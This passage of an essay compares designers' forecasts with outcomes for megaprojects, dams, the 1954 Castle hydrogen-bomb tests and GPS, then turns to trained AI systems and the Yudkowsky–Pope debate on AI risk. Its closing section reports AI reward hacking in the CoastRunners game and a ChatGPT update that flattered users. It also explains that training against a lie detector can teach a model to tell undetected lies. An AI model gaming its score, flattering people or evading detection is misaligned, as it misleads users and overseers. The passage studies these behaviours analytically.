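Hirschman's evidence was much weaker, coming from eleven projects financed by the World Bank. Flyvbjerg's *The Fallacy of Beneficial Ignorance* draws on a biography of Hirschman to show how he chose and described them. According to Hirschman's field notes, many project managers told him that their projects had failed. He later admitted privately that he had wanted to emphasize unexpected successes, but he didn't tell his readers. Because his sample favors successes, it can't show how often they happen, just as a list of famous bridge collapses can't show how often bridges fail.

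The mill didn't stay a success either. Flyvbjerg (2018), in *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand*, points out that Lavagnon Ika, who defends the Hiding Hand, calls the mill "a disastrous development failure". Flyvbjerg adds that several of Hirschman's other successes turned into failures soon after Hirschman finished his study.

### Dams and their long tail

Ansar, Flyvbjerg and colleagues (2017), in *Big Is Fragile*, give more detail on 245 large dams built between 1934 and 2007. Three in four cost more than estimated. The average overrun was 96 per cent, but the median was only 27 per cent. (This isn't independent evidence, because the larger database includes 243 dams with the same average and they are presumably mostly the same ones.)

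The average and the median differ so much because a few dams went far over budget. Ten hypothetical dams that cost 0.8, 0.95, 1.05, 1.15, 1.24, 1.3, 1.5, 1.9, 2.7 and 7 times their estimates would have a median of 1.27 and an average of 1.96, as in the real data. Without the last dam, the average falls to 1.4, while the median falls only to 1.24. Among the real dams, about one in five cost at least double its estimate and one in ten cost more than triple.

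A builder can't save more than the whole estimate, but there is no limit to how far a dam can go over budget. A dam that is 90 per cent complete is also worth no more than one that nobody has started, so its owners have a strong reason to keep paying. Hirschman hoped that this kind of commitment would make people inventive, but they may simply spend more instead. Argentina and Paraguay began the Yacyretá dam in 1973 and fully completed it 38 years later. World Bank evaluators concluded that the bank had a good case for stopping the project at several points before the main construction was too far advanced.

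Dams also have little room to exceed expectations. A hydroelectric dam can't generate more than its turbines allow, even in a flood, but a severe drought can cut its output to almost nothing. Across the 84 dams for which Ansar and colleagues had data, benefits fell short by at least 11 per cent on average.

Planners typically forecast that a dam's benefits will be 1.4 times its cost, so a dam that costs 1.4 times its estimate only breaks even. Ansar and colleagues found that 47 per cent of the dams cost at least that much, counting construction alone. If benefits also fall 11 per cent short, a dam breaks even at about 1.25 times its estimated cost. The median dam cost slightly more than that, so a little over half would lose money. That is a bad record, but the share is smaller than the 82 per cent of dams that Flyvbjerg and Sunstein count as malevolent.

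### What Hirschman's defenders say

Two of the three scholars who replied to Flyvbjerg in *World Development* in 2018, Ika and Graham Room, objected that he had measured too little, because a project can have effects far beyond its direct costs and benefits. An irrigation project in Peru, for instance, ran into long delays while officials reconsidered its purpose. But it became a model for dividing land into small family farms, and Hirschman reported that it trained administrators who could do the same elsewhere, effects that a count of first-year use would not include.

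Flyvbjerg and Sunstein defend the use of first-year figures by arguing that projects with a poor first year also tend to do poorly later. That defence is reasonable for a railway, but it doesn't help with Hirschman's main example, in which the bamboo flowered in the mill's seventh year. A test based on construction cost and first-year output would miss both the disaster and the response to it.

In a review of transport projects cited by Flyvbjerg, the economist Roger Vickerman found that wider benefits, where they exist, typically add 10 to 20 per cent to the direct ones, and that a gain in one region can be a loss in another. Among the 327 projects with both figures, the average benefit ratio was 0.89 and the average cost ratio 1.53. Adding 20 per cent to the benefits would raise the benefit ratio only to about 1.07. Some individual projects would become benevolent, but wider benefits of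 this size would not close the average gap. It is less clear whether the same percentages apply to land reform in Peru.

Ika's *Beneficial or Detrimental Ignorance* (2018) also accuses Flyvbjerg of attacking a straw man, and finds that the Hiding Hand was more common than the planning fallacy in 161 World Bank projects. According to Flyvbjerg, Ika asked project supervisors to recall a project and rate its performance on a seven-point scale. Ika counted ratings of 1 to 3 as failure and 4 to 7 as success, so random answers would class 57 per cent of projects as successes. Supervisors may also remember their projects too favourably. These are serious weaknesses, and measured costs and traffic are better evidence.

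Even in Ika's figures, the Hiding Hand isn't typical. Flyvbjerg reports that Ika found underestimated costs combined with overestimated benefits in only 3 per cent of his projects, and the Hiding Hand four times as often, or in about 12 per cent. Most of the projects would then show neither pattern.

The defenders disagree about whether anyone can test the idea at all. Ika thinks so, but Lepenies (2018) argues that the fault is in Flyvbjerg's method, because a large statistical sample is the wrong way to judge qualitative work. Sunstein had said something similar in comments on a draft of Flyvbjerg's earlier paper, where he described the Hiding Hand as a story about a mechanism and not a testable hypothesis. (He then helped to test it.)

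Flyvbjerg replies that Hirschman called it a "general principle of action" and wrote in his book that people "typically" behave this way. He is right that Hirschman made a general claim and that such claims can be tested. But the sentence containing "typically" is about people starting projects because the task looks easier than it is, not about how often they succeed. In his article, Hirschman writes that people attack the unexpected difficulties "and sometimes even succeed", and that the threats and remedies offset each other "partially or wholly". So the test refutes the claim that solutions usually make up for the difficulties in full, but not the weaker claim that they sometimes do, which Flyvbjerg accepts.

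Hirschman also expected planners to learn from these experiences and judge later projects better. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein found no trend in cost overruns across 1,271 projects that opened between 1927 and 2011. This suggests that the profession as a whole did not learn, but a planner in one country could learn a lot from a project without affecting a worldwide average.

*Abolish, accept, apply* (Thiel and Grabher, 2023) describes a later attempt at a compromise, a "project behavior principle" under which both the planning fallacy and the Hiding Hand "prevail". Both do occur, but a planner deciding whether to build a dam needs to know how often each occurs. The best available figures still support Flyvbjerg's position.

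### Adaptation by people

The asymmetry argument is only about the system as built, so it could be right even if every project ended well. The flowering bamboo did only harm. The good surprise came from the managers, who were looking for something that would help the mill and could drop whatever didn't work. Nobody selects unanticipated features this way, so people's success at solving problems is no reason to expect those features to be helpful.

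For the same reason, Flyvbjerg and Sunstein's results are weak evidence for the asymmetry argument. The average railway in their sample had about a third fewer passengers than forecast, but its trains may have run exactly as their engineers predicted. Costs are more relevant, since unexpected soft rock makes a tunnel more expensive, but recorded costs already include any savings that people found along the way. If engineers meet a problem that would have cost 100 million and solve it for 20 million, the database records the 20 million overrun but not the 80 million they saved.

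In the weapons programmes that RAND studied, the engineers' solutions almost completely offset the effect of the difficulties on performance, but usually not on value for money.

People seem to do better when they can look for cheaper ways to reach a fixed goal. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein note that American regulations sometimes cost much less than predicted because companies invent new ways to comply. They think the benevolent and malevolent patterns are about equally common in that field, and the few small studies of it find no systematic bias in the forecasts. A company that has to reduce its emissions can try several methods and keep the cheapest, while the owner of a half-built dam has far fewer choices.

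Adaptation also takes time. The mill's managers could import pulp while they looked for other bamboo, and Voyager's engineers have had decades to find ways of saving power. When Ariane 5's guidance units shut down, the rocket broke up before anyone could respond, so the engineers could apply what they learned only to later flights.

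## How often systems radically outperform predictions

A few systems have far exceeded their designers' predictions on the first run. The best-known is a hydrogen bomb that exploded with two and a half times the force its designers expected. Many other famous successes are harder to classify because people remember the result better than the prediction.

### Six hydrogen bombs

In the spring of 1954, the United States tested six hydrogen bombs at Bikini and Enewetak, atolls in the Marshall Islands, in a series called Operation Castle. The series is a useful sample because every shot is on record, including the one that failed. The Defense Nuclear Agency's history of the series lists the actual yields. The forecasts below come from the Nuclear Weapon Archive (2006), a detailed but unofficial website. *Report of Commander, Task Group 7.1* (Ogle, 1954), an official technical report, is less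 useful for forecasts because censors deleted its descriptions of the devices before its release.

The yields are in megatons, and one megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT. Where the designers gave a range, the ratio uses its midpoint.

| Shot | First forecast | Last forecast | Actual yield | Ratio to first | Ratio to last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bravo | 6 | 6 | 15 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Romeo | 4 | 8 | 11 | 2.75 | 1.4 |
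| Koon | 1 | 1.5 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Union | 3–4 | 5–10 | 6.9 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Yankee | none | 9.5 | 13.5 | – | 1.4 |
| Nectar | 1.8 | 2–3 | 1.69 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

Bravo and Romeo both yielded more than twice what was first forecast, and Union yielded about twice its first forecast. Only Bravo more than doubled the last forecast made before its shot. The designers had raised their predictions for the other bombs after seeing Bravo's result, so Romeo's 11 megatons surprised them less.

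The revisions improved the forecasts for Romeo and Union but worsened those for Koon and Nectar. Nectar's first forecast had been only 6 per cent too high. The designers seem to have concluded from Bravo that their bombs were stronger than they had thought, which was true of some of the bombs. The median ratio of actual yield to last forecast is about 1.15, so the last forecasts had little overall bias, but they still varied widely in accuracy.

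Even this complete series slightly overrepresents successes. The test team cancelled one bomb because Koon's failure showed that a related design wouldn't work either, so the table omits a probable second failure, while Yankee's bomb was added to the schedule partly because the nearly identical Romeo had done so well.

### What the designers left out

Bravo's fuel was lithium deuteride, a solid compound of lithium and deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. When a neutron hits an atom of lithium-6, the lighter kind of lithium, the atom breaks into helium and tritium, an even heavier form of hydrogen. The tritium then fuses with the deuterium and releases a lot of energy.

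Lithium-6 was scarce in 1954 because the first American plant for separating it had just started up. It made up at most 40 per cent of the lithium in Bravo's fuel. The rest was lithium-7, which the designers expected to do almost nothing. But the fusion of tritium and deuterium releases very energetic neutrons, which can break up lithium-7 too and produce more tritium. The extra fusion also released more neutrons, which split more of the uranium around the fuel. That uranium supplied 10 of the 15 megatons.

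Romeo's result supports this explanation. Its fuel was ordinary lithium, which is more than 90 per cent lithium-7. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, Los Alamos was still considering in October 1953 whether to test the device, because nobody knew whether such cheap fuel would be any use.

Union's yield was about twice the first forecast, but lithium-7 can hardly explain this, because 95 per cent of the device's lithium was lithium-6. The designers may have been cautious for other reasons, or they may have made a second mistake.

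Koon was the first hydrogen bomb designed by the new laboratory at Livermore in California. Like the others, it had two stages, with a fission bomb that was supposed to compress and ignite a separate supply of fusion fuel. Neutrons from the first stage reportedly heated the second stage too early, so it compressed poorly. Fusion contributed only 10 kilotons of the 110-kiloton yield.

The designers of both Bravo and Koon overlooked an effect of neutrons, which made extra fuel in Bravo and spoiled the explosion in Koon. The asymmetry argument predicts more shortfalls like Koon than excesses like Bravo, but two bombs are far too few to test that. Romeo adds little because its excess came from the same overlooked reaction as Bravo's.

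Novelty alone doesn't explain the large errors. *Castle Bravo*, an official history (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013), describes Mike, the first full-scale test of a thermonuclear device, which the United States conducted in 1952. Its designers expected a yield of about 10 megatons if it worked, and the actual yield was 10.4. Mike used liquid deuterium as fuel instead of lithium deuteride, so the designers' ignorance about lithium-7 didn't matter.

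### Whose prediction did Bravo beat?

The National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) also gives the planners' expectation as 6 megatons, and Brookings' *Castle Bravo* puts it at five to six. Bravo's yield was therefore 2.5 to 3 times the prediction, which counts as radical outperformance.

It is less clear whether the designers thought 15 megatons was possible. The Nuclear Weapon Archive gives their predicted range as 4 to 8 megatons. Kunkle and Ristvet write that the scientists running the tests had asked Los Alamos for the highest yield to prepare for, and that the reply, which arrived by radio on 18 February, allowed for a yield as large as the actual one. Los Alamos described this yield as one "which is not expected but should be allowed for in safety considerations". William Ogle, who commanded the scientific group, had already told his staff in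 December to plan safety measures for more than 15 megatons.

The two accounts may describe different things, since a range of likely yields needn't include the worst case. If they conflict, Kunkle and Ristvet's is more convincing because they cite a particular message. Bravo therefore greatly exceeded the designers' central prediction but stayed within the limit they had set for safety.

### More than anyone wanted

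Bravo's designers wanted a powerful bomb that an aircraft could carry, and in that respect they were delighted. The solid fuel worked so well that the military withdrew a bulky liquid-fuelled bomb it had already put into service.

The test was a disaster for the people nearby. Kunkle and Ristvet estimate that fallout overexposed about 665 islanders. It also fell on the 23 crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom later died, apparently from complications. Contamination made the control bunker at Bikini unusable, so the task force fired the remaining shots there by radio from a ship.

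The large yield also interfered with the experiment. Ogle reports that Bravo destroyed a camera shelter 7,500 feet away, and that photographers had to film a later shot from ten miles away. Fallout raised the background radiation at Enewetak, more than 150 miles from Bikini, which made it harder for chemists to look for new elements in the debris.

Kunkle and Ristvet argue that Bravo's fallout would have reached the inhabited atolls even if the bomb had performed as predicted, so not all the harm can be blamed on the extra nine megatons. Union, which was fired from a barge in deep water, had less than half of Bravo's yield, but its cloud was 45 miles across after ten minutes and still growing. Bravo was dirtier partly because it exploded on a coral reef, and heavy coral particles fell back to earth quickly.

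### GPS and network mail

Global Positioning System (GPS) satellites originally broadcast two positioning signals. The US military intended the more precise one for itself. The coarser one was open to civilians and also helped military receivers lock on to the precise signal. Tests in the late 1970s showed that the coarse signal was much more accurate than planned. The error is usually given as about 20 to 30 metres, compared with an expected 100 or more.

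If those figures are right, the error was less than a third of the prediction, which easily counts as radical outperformance. But the figures tend to appear in later accounts, and the 100 metres may have been closer to a modest promise than to the engineers' best estimate. Nobody had much reason to predict the coarse signal's accuracy carefully, because its main job was to help receivers find the precise one.

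The US military didn't welcome the extra accuracy, because an enemy could use it too. From 1990, the military deliberately added errors to the civilian signal, which brought the typical worst error back to about 100 metres. Civilian users would have liked to keep the extra accuracy, but the practice continued until President Clinton ended it in May 2000.

The ARPANET, the network that preceded the internet, exceeded expectations in another way. The US Defense Department began it in 1969 so that researchers could use one another's computers remotely. Two years later, Ray Tomlinson, an engineer at the company that built the network, adapted a program for leaving messages on a single computer so that it could send them to other computers. The project's 1978 completion report describes the popularity of network mail as the biggest surprise of the programme.

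Email made the network far more useful, but it can't be counted among systems that doubled their predicted performance. It was a use that hardly anyone had planned, and it didn't make the network's lines carry data any faster. We also can't calculate an outcome ratio for email, because the designers hadn't predicted how much of it people would send.

### Breaks in a trend

AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of artificial intelligence, searched 37 technological trends for sudden jumps, including trends in the height of buildings and the speed of crossing the Atlantic (Grace 2020). The researchers extended each trend from its past values and looked for advances far above the line. They called such an advance a discontinuity and measured it by the number of years the old trend would have taken to reach the same level.

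One study found ten events that clearly broke from the earlier trend, each bringing more than a century's worth of progress at the previous rate. They include the first nuclear weapons, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic and the George Washington Bridge. Another five clear cases each brought between ten and a hundred years' worth. The study also found 48 jumps in trends that were too short or irregular for the jumps to mean much.

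The people who built the systems behind these ten events usually expected large improvements, so most of the events are not cases of systems radically outperforming predictions. The George Washington Bridge had a record span because its engineers designed it to have one. Nuclear explosives were more than 2,000 times as powerful per pound as the best chemical ones, but the United States wouldn't have spent the equivalent of $23 billion developing them without expecting a very large improvement.

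Other jumps happened when a technology crossed a threshold. Aircraft had been getting faster for years, but they couldn't set a record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. The first nonstop crossing, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best liners. Similarly, an unpowered missile has to travel extremely fast to cross an ocean, so the first long-range missiles were bound to break the speed record by a huge margin. Grace points out that someone following rocket progress could have predicted this.

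Some of these systems disappointed their owners. The Great Eastern, a British steamship of 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, as its designer had planned, but its owners never filled its holds and sold it after years of losses. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, opened the same year, cut the time to send a brief message from over a week to minutes or hours, but failed after about a month.

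The closest thing to a real surprise on the list is a material that physicists discovered in 1987, which conducts electricity without resistance at temperatures up to about 90 degrees above absolute zero. The accepted theory had seemed to rule this out above about 30 degrees. But the theorists were predicting what nature allows, not how well a device someone had designed would work.

A system can also far exceed its designers' prediction without breaking the trend. Bravo's yield was 2.5 times the prediction but only about 1.4 times that of Mike, which had exploded 16 months earlier.

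The apparent size of a discontinuity also depends on the growth curve researchers assume. The Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of its time if ships had been growing at a steady rate, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if their growth had been accelerating, as warships' growth had. Comparing a system with its designer's written forecast avoids this problem.

About 32 per cent of the trends contained at least one of the large, clear jumps. Grace warns that this is at best an upper bound for trends in general, because the team looked for trends likely to contain jumps. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts' companion page on whether human-level AI will arrive suddenly, also excludes the moment when a quantity first rises from zero, because its measure would otherwise count the first scooter of a new brand as infinitely many years of progress. The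 same problem arises with network mail, which also started from zero.

Neither figure tells us how often systems exceed their designers' predictions. To find that out, somebody would have to start with the predictions.

### Estimating a rate

A list of famous successes can't show how often systems radically outperform predictions, just as a list of famous bridge collapses can't show how often bridges fail. Operation Castle is a complete series of tests, but it is well known largely because of Bravo, so its rate of one in six (or two or three in six, measured against the first forecasts) is no guide to other series.

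It is better to take a sample that someone chose for another reason and count the cases. If there are none, the sample still sets a limit. Suppose a proportion *p* of all systems radically outperform. The chance that a random sample of *n* systems contains none is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

The 95 per cent upper bound is the highest rate of radical outperformance that would still leave at least a 5 per cent chance of finding no cases in the sample.

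| Systems examined, with no case found | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 22 | 13% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Marshall and Meckling write only that, in a sample of 22 American weapon systems from the 1950s, performance was in some instances "somewhat better than expected". This suggests that no system was twice as good as its designers had predicted, since they would surely have mentioned it, but they published no table of performance to confirm this. The upper bound on how often systems do this well is 13 per cent if there were no such cases among the 22, and about 20 per cent if they overlooked one.

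Their cost figures are more definite. In both versions of the adjusted ratios, none of the 22 systems cost half its first estimate or less, and the lowest ratio was 0.6. Nine systems cost at least twice as much as estimated in one version, and ten did in the other. Of the ten systems with usable dates, none was early.

The bound is justified only if the 22 systems are like a random draw from the systems we care about, but they are Cold War weapons, and we also care about bridges, software and satellites. Low bids from contractors also made it very hard for any weapon to cost half its estimate.

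The spread of forecasting errors gives a second, rougher estimate. Perry and colleagues found that weapons of the 1960s typically differed from their performance specifications by 30 or 40 per cent. Suppose that errors follow a bell curve on a scale where doubling and halving are equally large. The chance of doubling a prediction then depends on the scatter and the bias:

| Typical error | Doubles, no bias | Doubles, median ratio 0.8 | Halves, median ratio 0.8 |
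|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.03% | practically 0 | 0.9% |
| 35% | 2.4% | 0.4% | 9% |
| 70% | 16% | 10% | 25% |

With a typical error of 35 per cent and no bias, about one measure in 40 would turn out at least twice as good as predicted. If a modest bias made the typical system fall short by a fifth, only about one in 230 would do that well, and one in 11 would be half as good as predicted or worse. Radical shortfalls would then be about 20 times as common as radical outperformance.

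These percentages are for a single measure. If a system has five independent measures, each with a 2.4 per cent chance of doubling its prediction, the chance that at least one will do so is about 11 per cent. A newspaper could then truthfully report that the system had performed twice as well as expected, even if the other four measures were disappointing.

The bell curve is a convenient guess, and it probably makes extreme results look too rare. Bravo's designers had left out an entire reaction, which is a different kind of mistake from an ordinary forecasting error. On the other hand, many measures have a ceiling that the bell curve doesn't account for. A chemical plant that its planners expect to run at 90 per cent of design capacity, for example, will almost never reach 180 per cent.

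A reasonable guess is that a few per cent of performance measures turn out twice as good as predicted when the technology is new, and far fewer when it is familiar. The evidence doesn't justify a more exact estimate, and the weapons sample alone can't rule out a rate several times higher.

### Where the large gains come from

In the clearest cases, the designers' predictions left out a process that added to the effect they wanted. Lithium-7 increased Bravo's yield, and wind cleaned the rover Opportunity's solar panels. These are good counterexamples to the asymmetry argument because nobody had selected either feature for its benefits.

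But an omitted process can double a system's output only if the system has something in reserve. Bravo's designers thought most of the bomb's lithium was inert, but it turned out to be fuel. Few machines contain such a reserve. If a pump's motor is already working at full power, an overlooked effect can recover energy the pump was wasting, but it can't make the motor more powerful.

The lithium reaction also wasn't a random side effect. A hydrogen bomb has to produce a flood of energetic neutrons to work, and those neutrons acted on the material next to them. The reaction was therefore more likely to affect what the bomb was built to do than, say, a vibration in a pump's shaft would be to affect what the pump was built to do. But it wasn't certain to help, as the Koon test shows.

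Cautious figures account for other apparent gains, such as those of the long-lived spacecraft and perhaps GPS.

A third group of gains comes from users who find a new purpose for a system. The Great Eastern failed as a passenger ship but later laid a working telegraph cable across the Atlantic. *Techniques of Systems Analysis*, a RAND Corporation work quoted on the blog Isegoria, describes a similar case in which a rocket booster developed for the American Navaho cruise missile became the basis for the engine of an intercontinental missile. These gains depend on somebody noticing the opportunity, so they resemble the gains from Hirschman's inventive managers more than those from Bravo's lithium.

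*Techniques of Systems Analysis* also describes how forecasts for a whole technology can be too optimistic about the first few years and too pessimistic about later ones. Between 1945 and 1947, competent engineers promised wonderful electronic computers within a year or two. By 1949 they had built only modest ones, and some joked that the promised machines were always 18 months away. Yet almost all the better machines were working well by 1951, and about five years later buyers could get computers that exceeded even the wilder predictions of 1946. Most of the early machines were late, and the later ones were new designs, so the field could far exceed its forecasts without any single computer doing so.

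An omitted process rarely surprises designers twice, because they include it in their next calculation. Yankee, which also used partly enriched lithium, exceeded its forecast by only about 40 per cent. The military then developed a smaller bomb from Bravo's device. Its designers predicted 4 megatons, and a 1956 test yielded 4.5.

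## Systems that are trained rather than designed

After the test, Bravo's designers could name the reaction they had overlooked, but the developers of a large AI model usually can't identify what they missed, because they never specified most of what the model does internally. They write a procedure that adjusts billions of numbers until the model scores well, and nobody chooses the individual numbers. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, calls such systems "grown, not crafted", as Lawfare reports.

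The asymmetry argument's third premise is that nobody selected an unanticipated feature for serving the system's purpose. Training is a problem for this premise because it selects features that no developer foresaw. However, it selects them for raising a score, which may differ from what the developers want. A trained system can therefore be more able than its developers expected and also behave worse than they expected, so the question of whether it meets expectations needs separate answers for ability and behaviour.

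### Features that training keeps

A language model learns by predicting the next word of a text. It gives every possible word a probability, and its error, called the loss, is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to the right word. The loss is 0.69 if *p* is one half and 2.3 if *p* is one tenth. The training procedure calculates how a tiny change to each of the model's numbers, called weights, would affect the loss. It then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over an enormous amount of text.

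In 2017, Alec Radford and two colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. They found a single unit in the model that tracked whether a review was favourable. They had not trained it to judge reviews, but whether the writer is pleased helps predict the next character, so training had kept the feature. With a little extra training on labelled examples, the model classified film reviews better than systems built for that job.

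In Fisher's geometric model, a random change to a complex design usually does harm, but a small change directly toward the best point always helps. Training makes directed changes, but the direction is only approximate because it is estimated from a small sample of the data at each step. A feature that survives millions of these steps is more like a mutation that has spread through a species than a new mutation.

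Quintin Pope, an AI researcher whose 2023 essay rejected Yudkowsky's rocket comparison, also doubts that only a few arrangements of a model's parts work. Researchers can swap neighbouring layers of a language model with little loss of performance. They can also train copies of a model on different tasks and add the resulting weight changes together to get one model that does several of the tasks. Developers often get a better model by doubling its size and changing nothing else, whereas Pope points out that a rocket would explode if its builders doubled its fuel tanks at random.

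Pope also cites a study in which researchers trained an image classifier with nearly 30 million weights by adjusting only 40 numbers. In Fisher's model, large changes are much less harmful with 40 dimensions than with 30 million, so the asymmetry argument would be much weaker if the classifier effectively had only 40. But a reader of Pope's essay noticed that the researchers had carefully chosen the 40 directions. The study shows that 40 good directions are enough to learn the task, but not that a large random change in the other directions would be harmless.

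Training also selects only the weights. People still choose the data and write the training code, and an unnoticed bug in that code is no more likely to help than a vibration in a pump's shaft. Even in the weights, training removes a feature only if it worsens the score under conditions that came up in training.

### A better score and a worse result

In 2016, OpenAI trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game that gives players points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could drive in circles and hit the same three targets whenever they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, but its average score was about 20 per cent higher than that of human players.

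The developers had not anticipated the circling, which training selected because it earned points. It succeeded by that measure, but the developers wanted a program that won races.

A simple map shows how a score and its developers' aim can agree at first and then come apart. Suppose the design with the highest score lies 10 miles east of the starting point, while the design the developers really want lies 6 miles east and 4 miles north. Training moves due east:

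| Miles moved east | Distance from highest score | Distance from what developers want |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 7.2 |
| 6 | 4 | 4.0 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 5.7 |

Training a system to raise a score can at first improve both the score and the system's behaviour. With further training, the score can keep rising while the behaviour gets worse, though it is still better than at the start. Developers who look only at the score won't notice the decline.

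In April 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that made the chatbot flatter its users and agree with them too readily, and withdrew it within days. The company explained that it had begun to use people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional score in training, and that this had probably weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

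Developers can try to fix the score, such as by penalizing flattery, but they need a reliable way to detect the fault. If they penalize a model whenever they catch it lying, and their detector misses some kinds of lie, they are training it partly to be honest and partly to tell the lies that the detector misses. Their test results would improve whether the model became more honest or learned to tell those lies.

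### What ice cream shows

Yudkowsky argues that training can produce goals very different from the ones developers had in mind, and his usual example is evolution. Natural selection favoured people who wanted sugar and fat because they left more descendants. People later invented ice cream, which appeals to those tastes more strongly than anything our ancestors ate but doesn't particularly help people have descendants.

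Pope thinks the comparison is misleading because evolution shapes preferences only indirectly, through a genome that sets up a brain to learn from rewards during a person's life. A modern child who eats ice cream gets a reward and learns to like it, as we should expect. Pope sees our ancestors and modern children as two separately trained learners, so he thinks we can learn little from the difference between their tastes about how one trained system will behave in new surroundings. He draws the practical lesson that developers shouldn't reward an AI for bad actions, but adds that this may not be easy, because they often train the reward system too and don't fully know what it rewards.

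Several readers objected that this assumes the difficulty away. An AI that is never rewarded for a bad action in training may still meet a new situation and find an action that nobody thought to reward or punish. Pope is right that evolution is a poor guide to how often this will happen, but his critics are right that it can, and in those situations the asymmetry argument partly applies again. Selection gives developers a reason to expect a feature to be useful in the conditions where they trained it, but that reason weakens as the system moves further from those conditions.

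### Whose mistake is it?

Yudkowsky and Soares expect people to succeed in building very capable AI systems but to fail at alignment, which means getting those systems to do what people want. In the preface to *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, a transcript of a September 2021 chat, Soares puts the chance that AI will match the full range of human abilities by 2070 at about 85 per cent. Yudkowsky was therefore talking about alignment when he said that a mistake about a first rocket is unlikely to make it fly better.

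Yudkowsky made the remark while granting that he must be wrong about something himself, which Pope found baffling. Yudkowsky is an outside critic giving reasons the rocket will fail, not its builder. If some of those reasons are mistaken, the rocket should be more likely to succeed.

Suppose someone thinks a project has an even chance of failing, then finds three independent arguments that each double the odds of failure. The odds become 8 to 1, or 89 per cent. If one argument turns out to be worthless, the odds drop to 4 to 1, or 80 per cent. Pope allows one exception. If Yudkowsky began by thinking that humanity had a one in a million chance, and his evidence had raised it to one in 10,000, then losing some of that evidence would make him more pessimistic. Nothing else Yudkowsky says suggests that he reasons this way.

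Yudkowsky's defenders read the remark differently. They took him to mean that engineering problems are often harder than most people think, as this one is if he is right and the optimists are wrong, but rarely easier, as it is if he is wrong.

Both sides seem to be right about different mistakes. Errors in the developers' plan will probably hurt it, while errors in the case against the plan will probably help it. Yudkowsky's remark supports pessimism only if we already regard the optimists as the engineers and their view as the plan. We can't infer from it how many errors the plan contains.

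One of Pope's readers added that outsiders often overestimate how hard a problem is because they can foresee obstacles without foreseeing the solutions. Someone considering spaceflight in 1940 might easily have realized that the heat of re-entry would destroy a ship, but not that engineers would invent tiles to withstand it. A defender of Yudkowsky replied that the engineers didn't solve that problem by accident. This is true, but the tiles, like the solutions Hirschman described, can still make a pessimistic forecast wrong, even if every unplanned feature of the rocket does harm.

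Pope gives the example of generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to make images and another learns to spot fakes. Yudkowsky had once assumed that they could not have worked on the first attempt, but their inventor, Ian Goodfellow, says they worked within a day. A reader replied that these networks are notoriously unreliable, and passed on a rumour that many people had tried similar ideas before Goodfellow and failed. If the rumour is true, Goodfellow's first attempt is famous partly because nobody published the earlier failures.

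### One attempt or many

The asymmetry argument applies best to a system on its first run, and Yudkowsky thinks the run that matters most will be a first one, because if a sufficiently powerful AI is misaligned, nobody will survive to build a corrected version. Adler's review of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares this to landing on Mars. Engineers can only approximate the conditions in tests, and the Mars Polar Lander was apparently lost because they had not anticipated those conditions perfectly. The book argues that controlling a superintelligence would be like the hardest space missions, but harder.

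In April 2023, SpaceX's Starship rocket exploded on its first full test flight, and Yudkowsky used the failure to illustrate how rarely engineers get such things right the first time. Critics replied that SpaceX had chosen to launch early because it could afford to lose the rocket. The explosion therefore doesn't show how much more SpaceX would have had to spend to succeed on the first attempt. One critic added that having no second chance is different from having no chance to experiment, because developers can learn from thousands of weaker systems even if the final one has to work the first time.

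How much developers can learn about a stronger system from weaker ones depends on whether the weaker ones fail in the same ways. The software that destroyed Ariane 5 had flown successfully for years on Ariane 4, whose lower speeds never triggered the fault.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that the book relies on parables and analogies instead of evidence. The complaint is fair for the rocket comparison, which can suggest what might go wrong with an AI but not how often it will. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* argues that Yudkowsky and Soares greatly overestimate how much superhuman intelligence would transform the world and underestimate how easily people could keep control.

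### Forecasts of ability

AI developers seldom publish a prediction before they train a model, but OpenAI did something close to it for GPT-4. Its technical report of March 2023 describes how the company trained much smaller models in the same way, using at most one ten-thousandth of the computing power, and fitted their results to the formula

loss = *aC*ᵇ + *c*

where *C* is the amount of computation, *b* is negative, and *c* is the loss that no amount of computation would remove. If *b* were −0.05, for instance, 10,000 times as much computation would cut the removable part of the loss by 37 per cent. OpenAI made its forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, and the final loss matched it closely.

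The loss doesn't show what a model can do, so OpenAI also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve a set of programming problems. It set aside the 15 hardest and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were good for five groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the sixth, which was the easiest.

GPT-4 also did unexpectedly well on a test of hindsight bias, in which the model judges whether a bet was sensible given what the person knew at the time. Earlier models had done worse as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. So its developers very accurately forecast the quantity that training directly improves, but had more trouble forecasting particular skills. This is the best published comparison of a developer's own forecast with the outcome. It shows hardly any bias in either direction, but it covers one model, and OpenAI decided what to report.

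Outside forecasters have often been too low. In August 2021, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best AI results on several tests by the following June:

| Test | Median forecast | Actual result | Outcome ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% | 4.0 |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% | 1.2 |
| Images altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% | 0.95 |

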